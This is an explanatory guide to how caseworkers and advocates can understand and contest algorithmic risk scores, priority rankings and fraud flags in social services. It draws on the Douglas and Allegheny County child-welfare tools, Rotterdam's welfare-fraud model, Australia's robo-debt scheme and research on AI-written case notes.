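# How frontline workers can understand and challenge algorithmic decisions in social services

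## What does it mean for a caseworker to contest a score?

Many social services agencies use algorithms to help decide which families to investigate for possible harm to children, which homeless people to house next, how many hours of home help a disabled or older person receives, and which benefit claims to check for fraud. An algorithm here is a procedure a computer follows to turn recorded facts about a person into a result. The client is the person or family the decision affects. Frontline workers are the people who deal with clients directly, including caseworkers, call screeners and assessors inside the agency, and counsellors and advocates outside it. To contest a result is to argue that it is wrong and try to get it changed. Contestability is the property of a system and the procedures around it that makes this possible in practice.

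### Four kinds of result

A *risk score* is a number representing the estimated chance of a specified future event, such as a child's removal from home within two years. A *priority ranking* orders clients to decide who is offered scarce help first. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania ranks homeless people for housing this way because demand exceeds supply, according to *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Vaithianathan and Kithulgoda, 2020). A client's place in a ranking depends on everyone else in it, so a person in great need can still get nothing.

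A *level of care* is an amount of help, such as twenty hours of home help a week. An assessor records how much assistance a client needs with washing, dressing and eating, and a program calculates the level from that record. A *fraud flag* is a mark on a file that prompts a check or a demand for money. A program might compare the income a client reported with the income in tax records and flag every file where the two differ.

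Any of these can come from a fixed rule or from a trained model. People write the steps of a fixed rule, such as how many points to give for needing help with dressing and how many hours to allot for each point total. A worker who has the rule can redo the sum. For a trained model, a program rather than a person sets the weights, fitting them to past cases so that they predict some recorded event as well as possible. Modellers call this event the *target*.

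Whether a system uses hand-written rules or a trained model matters to anyone who wants to contest a result. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, a study of professionals who work with predictive software, point out that experts could read and question the rules of older, hand-written systems. With an opaque model, they have to guess how it works from how its outputs vary with its inputs. But not all trained models are opaque, and fixed rules can also be hard to read. Citing the legal scholar Danielle Citron, Kluttz and colleagues note that programmers can alter a policy while turning it into code, and that administrators cannot see the change.

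### How to read a risk score

Douglas County, Colorado, has one of the more thoroughly described risk scores in child protection. When a teacher, police officer or relative reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers usually decides whether to investigate ("screen in" the report) or take no further action ("screen it out"). In early 2017 the county asked a research group in New Zealand whether a model could help with this choice. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' project page for the *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a year-long randomised trial began in February 2019, in which some teams saw the score and others did not. In May 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) still listed Douglas among the counties using such aids.

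*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the developers' method. They began with 221,519 records from the Denver area and Larimer County, each describing one child named in one report. They dropped 41 predictors that concerned race, which left 460. Of these, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits, 155 its history with child welfare and juvenile justice, and 51 the age and gender of the people involved. The remaining 36 count open cases and the people named in the report, with their roles. The developers wanted to predict whether the child would be removed from home within 24 months if the county screened the report in.

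The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the facts about the family and the b's are the weights. *Lasso* chooses weights that minimise prediction error while capping the sum of their sizes. The cap pushes many weights to exactly zero, which drops the corresponding facts from the formula. The developers also tried two methods that combine many decision trees. One of these, XGBoost, predicted removals better, but they kept lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

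Workers never saw the probability p for an individual child. The developers ranked children across greater Denver by probability and divided them into twenty equal groups. A score of 1 marks the 5 percent at lowest risk and a score of 20 the 5 percent at highest risk. A report that names several children gets the highest score among them. Low scores are more common than high ones in Douglas because families there are on average at lower risk than families elsewhere in the region.

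A score of 20 therefore gives a position in a queue, and a reader needs a second number to know what the position means. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, who studied transcripts of the teams' meetings, supply it. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within 24 months. Children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. Out of 100 children with the highest possible score, then, about 65 would not enter care in that time. (These figures date from the period of the study; the county has since updated the model.)

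A forecast of 35 percent is good if 35 in 100 such children enter care, so those 65 children are not necessarily errors. Similarly, a forecast of a 35 percent chance of rain can be good even though many of the days it covers are dry. A caseworker who correctly predicts that one top-scored family will stay together therefore hasn't shown that the score was wrong. The more promising argument is that this family differs from others with the same score in some important way that is missing from the model's data.

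A caseworker has several grounds for such an argument. Trainers told staff that the score reflects nothing about the current allegation, so it cannot measure whether the report is true. The score predicts removal, which is a decision by the authorities and not a direct measure of harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues call removal a "proxy" for the wider set of bad outcomes that better decisions might avoid. To check the proxy, they looked at deaths and near-deaths, and found that children who had ever scored above 16 were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later case involving one. That is fair evidence that the score tracks danger across many children, but it doesn't establish much about any one child.

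The developers also had reason to want workers to take the score seriously, because a caseworker who disagrees with it isn't necessarily right. When the developers scored old reports, they found that the county had screened in 46 percent of children with a score of 1, of whom 0.3 percent entered care within two years. It had screened out over 40 percent of children with a score of 20, and 27 percent of those were reported again and entered care.

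### Two positions and four acts

In Douglas County, the screening team decides whether to screen in a report. Under the procedure that Vaithianathan and colleagues describe, the team discusses the report and reaches a decision before looking at the score. It may screen in a report with a low score or screen out one with a high score, although the county planned for managers to review cases where a team wanted to screen out a high-scoring report. A worker who doubts a score can therefore act on that doubt the same morning.

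Even the caseworker who comes to know a family best may be unable to contest a score, or even see it. Douglas County chose not to show the score to the caseworkers who investigate, for fear of swaying their clinical judgement. Allegheny County has the same policy for its child-protection score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, neither the assigned investigator nor any caseworker ever sees it.

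A counsellor at a shelter, a community worker or a legal advocate may know things about the client that are not in any agency database, but has no authority to decide and often sees only the letter the client received. These workers can only argue the client's case to someone who has that authority.

What either worker can do also depends on what they are trying to change, and "contesting a score" covers at least four separate acts.

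*Correcting an input* means getting a wrong fact fixed and the result recomputed. The Douglas tool draws on a family's past records, and the county's system linked a person to a past record only when first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all matched. If a date of birth was missing, the model could miss part of a family's history. A faulty link could also attach a stranger's history to the family. Anyone can point out such a mistake, but only the agency can correct the record. The correction may not change the score, either because lasso gave the predictor a weight of zero or because the new probability falls within the same one of the twenty score bands.

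*Overriding* a score means making a decision that departs from it without changing the score itself. If a team screens out a family with a score of 19, the 19 stays in the system. The team may see no error in the calculation but know something the model doesn't take into account, such as that a social worker is already visiting the family. Only workers with the authority to decide can override a score, and in some services no frontline worker has that authority.

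*Helping with an appeal* means supporting a client who formally asks the agency, a tribunal or a court to review a decision. The client challenges the decision and its legal basis, and the score is one piece of evidence among others. Suppose a computer program cuts a disabled man's home help from twenty hours to twelve. His advocate could win by showing that he cannot safely get out of bed alone, even without knowing how the program works.

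*Objecting to the system as a whole* means arguing that the rule or model is unlawful, unfair or aimed at the wrong target, whatever result it gave this client. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme illustrates why this is separate from contesting an individual result. Over four years, a government program automatically matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised debts against people whose records appeared not to match. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) recount in *Conceptualising Contestability* that people could take their debt notices to the administrative appeals tribunal, which overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the scheme in general. The scheme continued anyway, and the government conceded that it was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Successful appeals helped the people who brought them, but many others never contested their notices.

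### Where the idea of contestability comes from

The term "contestability" came into machine-learning design from mental health. *Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated tool that assesses and trains psychotherapists, and proposes contestability as a new principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. The therapist using this tool is both the expert and the person being assessed. The designers worried that managers might use its ratings crudely against therapists, which would harm patients too.

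The proposed remedies mostly concerned the software's features and how it was introduced. Designers would introduce the system in stages, with expert users giving feedback. Users would be able to break an overall rating into its parts and trace each prediction back to what produced it. They would also be able to ask questions and record their disagreement, so that harm spread across many cases becomes visible.

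Kluttz and colleagues extended the idea to the professions in general. Their main case is lawyers who use software to sort documents for litigation. They worry that experts who merely receive a system's output will lose skill and stop feeling responsible, while software developers' ways of deciding quietly replace the profession's own. They want professionals to question the system as they work, by testing how the output shifts when the inputs change and feeding their expertise back into the model. They consider appeals and exception procedures insufficient because these leave the professional passive until something has gone wrong. The proposal is attractive, but they offer it as "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques", and they report that studies disagree on whether explanations lead people to better decisions.

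*Designing for Contestation*, a workshop paper by Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), shifts the emphasis to the person affected by the decision. It distinguishes "designing for contestability", which lets expert users interact with a system to improve its decisions, from "designing for contestation", which gives people the means to appeal. Its example is twelve Houston teachers who lost their contracts, in some cases because of a statistical performance measure whose workings a private company kept secret. The teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals without more information. They needed reasons and a procedure in which those reasons would count, rather than an interactive screen. Lyons and colleagues use Australian administrative law as a model for such a procedure. It provides for notice of a decision, a statement of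 reasons, and review by someone who can set the decision aside or send it back.

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles, one of which was contestability. Most treated contestability as a process that follows the decision, much like the processes for challenging a human official. Only a few discussed building the means of challenge into the system. The submissions also differed on whether contestability is a value in itself or a means to others such as accountability. They came mainly from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what welfare clients or their advocates would want.

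The disagreement is partly about who is contesting the score. A Douglas County team that must decide this morning gets little help from an appeal months later. If a mother's problem is that the agency will not listen, an interactive model she has no access to is not much use either. Each view also exposes a gap that the other tends to miss. The Douglas screen, as Eiermann and colleagues describe it, displayed the score and a chart of removal rates at each score, but not which of the 460 predictors had raised the score. The team had full power to override the score but very little information for contesting it, at least by the standard of Hirsch and colleagues, who wanted users to be able to trace a prediction to its sources.

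The outside worker doesn't fit easily into either account, because they are neither the system's user nor the subject of its decision. Some of the Australian submissions did ask that lawyers and other groups be able to contest on an affected person's behalf. Later work has tried to join the two views by providing opportunities for challenge at every stage, from the first design choices to review after the decision. The most systematic attempt is the framework by the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann (2025) argue in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* that even this literature focuses too much on the features of systems. They think people contest when they know how to, when their organisation's rules treat a challenge as legitimate and when its culture encourages one. Their argument is conceptual and grew out of a project on police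 software, but it applies readily to a caseworker who can override a score but whose supervisor dislikes overrides.

### Explanation, recourse and the burden of proof

An explanation tells someone how a system arrived at a result, but even a true and clear explanation can be no help. A client may learn that the number of past reports raised the family's score and still have nobody to take the matter to. Lyons and colleagues treat explanation as a necessary enabler of contesting a result, which also requires a route to a review and someone who can change the outcome.

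Contesting a score also differs from *recourse*, which in machine learning means changes a person could make to get a better result from the same model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The paper argues that recourse aims at the next decision, while contesting aims at undoing the last one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) adds that a person who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was right, while a person who contests it presumes that it may have been wrong.

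The two can differ widely in child protection. Most inputs to the Douglas score are past events, and a parent cannot undo a report made last year. About all the parent can do is wait, since many of the predictors count events in the last 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Suppose the agency tells the family that the score would have been 14 instead of 19 with two fewer past reports. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which different inputs would have produced a different result. It is no use to the family as recourse, but if one of those reports concerned another family with a similar name, it gives the caseworker a lead for contesting the score.

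Researchers disagree about who should have to find such a mistake. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving the affected person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and they leave it to that person to detect the error. They assign developers and agencies the separate task of showing that the model is reliable overall, which they call justification. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann hold that the operator should have to show that each individual decision was fair and followed the rules. Robo-debt supports their view, at least where the state is demanding money. Its central legal defect was that the letters pressed people to prove they owed nothing, when the law required the government to prove that they did.

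Whoever carries the burden has to know what would count as a mistake, and Freiesleben and colleagues offer useful notation for separating two kinds. Suppose an agency's policy is to investigate every family whose risk exceeds a threshold τ. It acts when p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the facts on file and p̂ is the model's estimate. By its own standard, it should act when p(x) > τ, where x is the true facts and p is the true probability given those facts. A gap between x̃ and x is a data error, which a frontline worker may well be able to document. A gap between p̂ and p is much harder to show, because nobody observes p. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest looking for other models that are equally well supported but give this person a different result, which is a job for a statistician.

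They also recognise a stronger ground for contesting a decision, which is that it is wrong about the person, whatever the probabilities were. If a student accused of cheating can prove they did not cheat, that should end the matter. A caseworker contesting a two-year forecast cannot offer such proof, because the two years have not happened yet. But the caseworker may have evidence that the model left out and that should outweigh the rest, such as the fact that the violent partner behind most of the earlier reports has moved away and has no contact with the children.

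## What can be wrong with a result, and what must a worker know to show it?

Frontline workers mostly have evidence about one client at a time. It can show that a record is wrong or that the model never received an important fact. But a result can also mislead because the model predicts the wrong event, makes more mistakes about some groups than others, or contains a programming fault. Sometimes an agency presents a budget limit as a finding about the client. A worker can rarely show any of these other problems from a single case, however well they know it.

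### Wrong records and missing facts

The simplest error is a wrong or outdated record. For example, a partner who moved out last year may still be listed in the household, or the file may show a missed appointment that the agency cancelled. These errors affect both fixed rules and trained models. To show one, a worker needs the agency's record of the value the program used on the day it ran. The worker also needs evidence that the value was wrong, such as a tenancy agreement, which the client often has.

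Recorded opinions are harder to dispute. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which caseworkers rate families from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) on a series of factors. Developers have since built the form into more complex algorithms. The researchers compared the ratings and case notes in 2,000 cases from Washington State. Where the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers had rated that factor "no risk" in 31.5 percent of cases.

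The researchers warn against treating this as an error rate. The same caseworker gave the rating and wrote the notes, and may have had a reason for the difference. For example, a caseworker may rate a case of past abuse high on the form but explain in the notes that the other parent now keeps the child safe. Still, a worker can compare the two for a single client, and a mismatch is a good reason to ask which one went into the score.

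Saxena and colleagues also found that "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A mother who distrusts the caseworker may therefore get a higher rating whether or not her child is in danger. Her advocate could argue that the cooperation entry describes a bad relationship with the agency, but it would be hard to prove the entry false.

Other facts never reach the model because it has no input for them. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analysed notes from an agency in the American Midwest and found that families' difficulties came partly from the child-welfare system itself, which watched parents closely and gave them little say in decisions. It also found that risk rose and fell during a case. Models that use easily counted facts about individuals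 miss much of this.

A missing fact calls for an override rather than a correction. To argue for an override, a worker needs the list of inputs, or they may count the same fact twice. For example, a screener might raise the level of concern because of three earlier reports without knowing that the score already reflects them.

### Faults that one case cannot show

A model's target, the outcome it is built to predict, may be a poor proxy for what the agency cares about. In Douglas County, for example, the model predicts removal from home, which may be a poor proxy for harm. Casework cannot reveal this problem. The worker needs to know how the developers defined the target and how past cases were labeled. The worker can then point out that the score predicts something other than the outcome under discussion, but only the agency and its developers can change the target.

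A model may also make more errors for some groups. Suppose it flags 20 of 100 migrant claimants and 10 of 100 others. If investigators find breaches in 16 of the 20 and 8 of the 10, the flags are equally reliable for both groups. If they find breaches in only 6 of the 20, most of the flags on migrants are false alarms. A caseworker whose three flagged migrant clients all proved innocent has reason to ask for these counts but cannot work them out alone.

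A coding or deployment fault makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. Workers in Allegheny County saw wrongly calculated child-protection scores for a time, and lawsuits exposed faults in the formulas that Arkansas and Idaho used for home care. If the program applies a fixed rule, a worker can catch such a mistake by redoing the calculation for one client, but agencies do not always share even simple rules. According to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet and a script to score benefit claimants for two decades. The newsroom's journalists had to obtain the file before they could reconstruct the calculation.

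A cut-off can mislead even when every score is right. If an agency can afford 1,000 investigations, it may call the 1,000 highest-scoring people "high risk". If it could afford only 500, it would not investigate the person ranked 700th, even though nothing about that person would be different. To show this, a worker needs to know how the agency chose the cut-off and where the client's score falls.

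| What is wrong | What would reveal it | Who holds that information | Can one case show it? | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong or outdated record | The stored value and evidence against it | The agency has the value; the client or worker often has the evidence | Yes | The agency, by correcting the record and recalculating |
| A relevant fact the model never receives | The list of inputs and knowledge of the client | The agency or developer has the list; the worker knows the client | Yes | A worker who may override, or a reviewer on appeal |
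| A target that stands in badly for the real concern | The definition of the target and the way past cases got their labels | The developer and the agency | No, though a case can illustrate it | The agency and the developer |
| More errors for some groups | Results and outcomes for many clients, by group | The agency, if it collects them | No | The agency and the developer |
| A coding or deployment fault | The code or written rule, and a test with known inputs | The developer and the agency's technical staff | Only if the worker has the rule; otherwise an odd result is just a clue | Technical staff; the agency must then review the affected cases |
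| A cut-off or budget limit presented as a finding | The client's score and the reason for the cut-off | Managers and elected officials | No | Managers and elected officials |

### Taking apart Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is an unusually well-documented example of how much access it takes to find such faults. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a trained model to score each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1. It investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 a year. Lighthouse Reports describes checks of bank statements and, in some cases, home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

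The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, even of a person's appearance. The model was a *gradient boosting machine*, a sequence of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by up to nine questions and assigns a number, and the program combines these numbers into a score. Training fits each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike the Douglas County formula, such a model has no single weight for each input, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

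The journalists spent nearly two years requesting material from governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them the model file. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising each input instead. The web page with the charts also contained real records, without names, which became part of the evidence about the model. The city confirmed it had disclosed them by mistake.

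With the model and the records, the journalists could test whether it flagged some groups more often. They used the city's own threshold, the top 10 percent of scores. Their simpler test, *statistical parity*, asks whether two groups have the same chance of a flag:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

This comparison can mislead if, for example, the women in the data are younger than the men. The second test, *controlled statistical parity*, holds the other recorded facts C fixed:

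P(flag | group A, C = c) = P(flag | group B, C = c)

To run this test, the journalists made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The women's copy produced 1.25 times as many flags as the men's. Listing everyone as having poor Dutch produced 2.22 times as many flags as listing everyone as having good Dutch. Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher. Parents were heavily over-represented among the people flagged, but changing parenthood alone had only a small effect, so most of the difference came from other facts associated with having children.

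When the journalists combined traits, a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a flag as one of a single Dutch man. They had chosen traits they already knew would raise or lower the score, so this figure compares two extremes.

These tests show that the model treated groups differently, but they cannot show whether it made more errors for some groups than others. The city didn't release the labels showing whom investigators had found in breach, so the journalists could not tell whether the flags for women were less accurate than those for men. Even with the labels, they would have needed data on people the city had picked at random, because tips and targeted checks could have concentrated past investigations on certain groups. Rotterdam did investigate a random sample, so it had much of what it needed for a fair comparison. Its code included a script to check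 whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city confirmed that it never used the script, although it said similar internal checks later found bias that it could not remove.

The material showed other faults. The label "fraud" covered accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones, so a high score did not estimate dishonesty. One input recorded each person's language as a number, and the city admitted it did not understand the code 0, which many people had. People with that code were over-represented among those flagged. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880, so the model's scores for young people were based on very few examples. A caseworker could not have discovered any of this from a client's file.

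The city evaluated the model and found it 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. In a random sample, investigators found breaches in about 21 of every 100 people. If that 50 percent refers to the share of flags that were correct, about 32 of every 100 flagged people had committed a breach. An outside expert whom the journalists consulted called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh given the city's figure, but a flag was still weak evidence that someone had committed a breach.

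### What claimants and officials could see

Claimants in Rotterdam did not learn that the model had selected them, and it is unclear whether the officers who investigated them knew, according to *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Not telling officers may protect their judgement, as Douglas County intended for its investigators, but it also prevents the people who meet the claimants from reporting that the model keeps selecting the wrong people. There was also no duty to individually notify people flagged by SyRI, a national fraud-detection system that a Dutch court struck down in 2020, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute.

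The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) follows two people who tried to find out more. One of them, Pepita Ceelie, 61, had been investigated twice, the second time because the model selected her, and was cleared both times. She entered her details into the journalists' reconstruction of the model, which started from an average person's score of 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.4174, and twenty years at the same address lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside central Rotterdam raised it above 0.4 again, and changing the gender to female raised it to 0.5123. Adding her adult son and her divorce brought it to 0.643.

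These steps are informative, but their sizes depend partly on the order in which she entered the facts. Across all the records, changing gender moved the average score by only about 0.02. The facts were also true, so she had no record to correct. Her real objection was to the system as a whole, because she thought the city should not use gender or an adult son to decide whom to investigate.

Oran, a 35-year-old whose name the reporters changed, fought a fraud accusation over a loan from a relative. He asked the city for his scores and received them five months later. They were in the top 15 percent, partly because of his postcode, a history of depression and social workers' assessments. But his file also showed that the city had picked him in a check on single men, not through the model. An advocate who challenged the model would have challenged the wrong thing, so one of the first facts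 to ask for is how the person was selected.

An advocate might also have consulted the city's public entry on the model, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, in the Algorithm Register. According to its English version, the algorithm did not process age or health status. But age was the most important input in the model file, and Oran's history of depression had raised his score. A worker can learn from a public description that a system exists, but needs the model's own list of inputs to know what it uses.

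Buszydlik and colleagues asked whether better explanations would have prevented the harm. They used a method from safety engineering that maps who controls a process and what feedback they receive, then looks for ways that control could fail. They identified five hazards: poor input data, staff who could not interpret the model's selections, claimants who did not know of its role, complaints that came late or never, and repeated investigations of people whom earlier checks had cleared. In their analysis, even the best possible explanations could reasonably reduce only two of these hazards, the staff's difficulty interpreting results and the claimants' difficulty complaining.

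The researchers tried one method of generating counterfactual explanations for the model, and some of the explanations changed up to 70 inputs at once. A claimant could do very little with a list that long. Another method might give shorter lists, but if the city chose not to tell claimants that the model had selected them, no explanation would reveal it. The analysis rests on public documents, because the city declined an interview, and other analysts might have listed different hazards. The conclusion still fits the evidence on the bias script and the unexplained language code, both of which required someone to check the system.

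The cut-off was also set outside the model. Each year the city decided how many people to invite on the basis of their scores, and the alderman responsible for welfare coordinated that number with the department. An explanation of the score would not have shown why the city stopped at 1,000 people.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after its Court of Audit warned that some of the inputs could produce biased results. The city then selected people at random while it tried to build a replacement. According to the Algorithm Register, it abandoned the replacement because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would act as proxies for a person's origin.

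### AI-written notes as a source of wrong inputs

Rotterdam's model used records that caseworkers had made. Software now drafts many such records. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English local authorities are trying out tools that record assessment meetings and summarise them in standardised templates. These tools use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

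Some of the resulting errors are easy to spot for someone who was in the conversation. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute described 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. One social worker found that the software had added signs of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned. Others found wrong names, or remarks about the weather where the record should have described a child's distress at the parents' arguments.

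A social worker who was in the room can catch an invented statement like that without seeing other cases, if they read the draft closely. Some of the people Bruff interviewed checked drafts line by line, while others spent two minutes on them. None thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen errors in colleagues' work. The interviews cannot show how common such errors are, and human notes have errors too. Parker, also at the institute, acknowledges that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own.

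A consistent slant is much harder to see. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people in London and had language models summarise both. The method resembles the Rotterdam test, in which only the recorded gender changed. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the sexes. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, the summary for an 84-year-old man mentioned "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes for a woman described her as "independent".

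A social worker who reads only the woman's summary may find nothing to object to, because the woman may well be independent in some ways. The slant is visible only in comparison with the man's version, which doesn't exist in ordinary practice. The study shows that a council has to test its own tool, because its social workers can't detect this bias by proofreading. Both models date from 2024 and their results differed sharply, so the study doesn't show that any particular council's tool is biased today.

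Language models can also miss facts in case notes. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used them to track families' progress in the notes of a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help show whether a case was progressing towards its goals, but they missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, which were the ones practitioners wanted help with.

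None of these researchers traced an AI-written error into a risk score. But software is already used to draft records and to score people from records, and combining the two creates that risk. Suppose the social worker had missed the suicidal thoughts that the AI invented. The template might then record a mental-health concern, the database might store it as a 1, and a model might use that value along with hundreds of others. Another worker looking at the case months later would see only a high score.

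Anyone reading the original note could ask the client whether the statement was true. The worker with only the score would have to learn that mental health was an input, see the stored value, find the note it came from, and then compare the note with what the client had said. If the agency had deleted the recording, the only evidence against the note might be the client's own account. Even if the note were corrected, the stored value might not change.

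Omissions are even harder to trace because there is no false statement to find. In Rotterdam, people with poor Dutch were less likely to have any caseworker comment in fields such as "attitude", and in the journalists' migrant-worker profile the missing comment slightly raised the score. Mistakes in one client's record can also affect how a model later scores other people, if they enter its training data. Rotterdam, for example, rebuilt its model every year from recent investigations. Research reviewed by Moon and colleagues has also found that some caseworkers deliberately change inputs to get a different result.

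Bruff wants decision-makers, including courts, to be able to identify AI-written records more easily. A worker would then know which notes to check against the client's account. To trace a score back to the right note, the worker would also need the agency to keep a dated copy of the inputs behind each score and record the source of each input.

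## How do workers decide whether to follow a score?

A worker who disagrees with a score can override it, follow it anyway, or adjust the information that goes into it. Researchers have studied this choice in two American counties, where trained models score reports of child abuse, and in Poland, where job centres used a fixed rule to sort unemployed people into groups. Workers in all three places had some authority to override the result, but they used that authority very differently.

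### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County introduced this tool at its child-protection hotline in 2016. It is a trained model that uses hundreds of facts from public records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Like the Douglas County tool, it gives a score from 1 to 20.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules at the time of the study. A call screener took the report, looked up the family's records, ran the tool and recommended whether to investigate. A supervisor, who also saw the score, made the final decision. The county called a score of 18 or more a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen the report out through an override process that included a written explanation. Below 18, the supervisor could depart from the score without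 that process. Workers also knew of a protocol under which high-risk reports about children under three went to investigation automatically.

The researchers visited the hotline office twice and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it. The study is therefore better evidence of how workers reason about scores than of how often they follow them.

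### What Allegheny's workers took into account

Workers said they decided whether to override a score mainly by looking at the details of the allegation and the family's situation. In one case, a score seemed to be high because the records included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and the workers screened the report in.

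Screeners could also consider why someone was calling. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and each new report could raise the score. A screener who had spoken to the people involved might recognise this as retaliation. Since 2018 the model has included the type of allegation, but only in broad categories such as "Parent/Child Conflict", which can cover anything from an ordinary argument to a serious one.

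Workers also relied on their own theories about the tool, because the county had deliberately told them little about it. The tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who knew the inputs would manipulate them to get the score they wanted. Screeners guessed scores before running the tool, and some workers ran it with and without a relative to see what changed. Many of their theories were right, such as that repeated reports and very young children raised the score. Their belief that larger families scored higher was only partly right. Other things being equal, more parents or alleged perpetrators raised the score, but more children lowered it.

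Workers who misunderstand how a factor affects a score can discount the score for a reason that doesn't apply. For example, a screener might blame a high score on a mother having five children, when having that many children actually lowers the score. Workers also adjusted the inputs, even though the details of how the score was calculated were kept from them. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them because they feared raising the score unfairly.

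Some workers followed high scores against their own judgement. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt they had exceeded it in some months. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers also found writing the explanations tedious. When they used them to point out a possible fault in the score, they often got no reply, or one explaining why the score was right. Some had given up sending feedback.

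Supervisors also felt pressure from investigators, who never saw the score and complained when they had to look into cases that seemed not to need it. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 because they thought investigators should not have the extra work. Recent override numbers or investigators' workload could therefore partly determine whether a family was investigated.

Many workers also thought the score didn't match their task, because they wanted to know whether a child was safe now and it forecast the chance of removal over two years. The developers had intended this longer view to complement the workers' short-term focus, and it could help with a family whose problems build up over many minor reports. Some workers liked the idea but didn't know how to combine the two kinds of risk, and others rejected it. One screener objected that the agency's own involvement raises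 the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child.

Workers may underestimate how much a score affects them. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. Researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the level for a mandatory screen-in.

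### How Douglas County's teams explained disagreement away

Douglas County recorded 52 screening meetings during its randomised trial, and Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of the 41 recordings that had saved properly. The meetings covered 207 referrals (the county's term for incoming reports), and teams spent about 12 minutes on each. Only some teams had access to the score, which they consulted after their first discussion.

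When the score matched their decision, teams noted the agreement and moved on. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good," one caseworker said. The researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with it. This is understandable in a short meeting, but a low score could reassure a team that had wrongly decided not to investigate.

Teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores. They found middle scores useless because they had to either investigate or not. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another team reacted the same way to an 8. Yet the chart beside the score showed that an 8, though near the middle of the scale, meant a fairly low risk, with less than a 5 percent chance of removal. The teams discussed the scores but never the percentages. However, the percentages differed only moderately across the middle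 of the scale, so teams may have lost little by ignoring small differences there.

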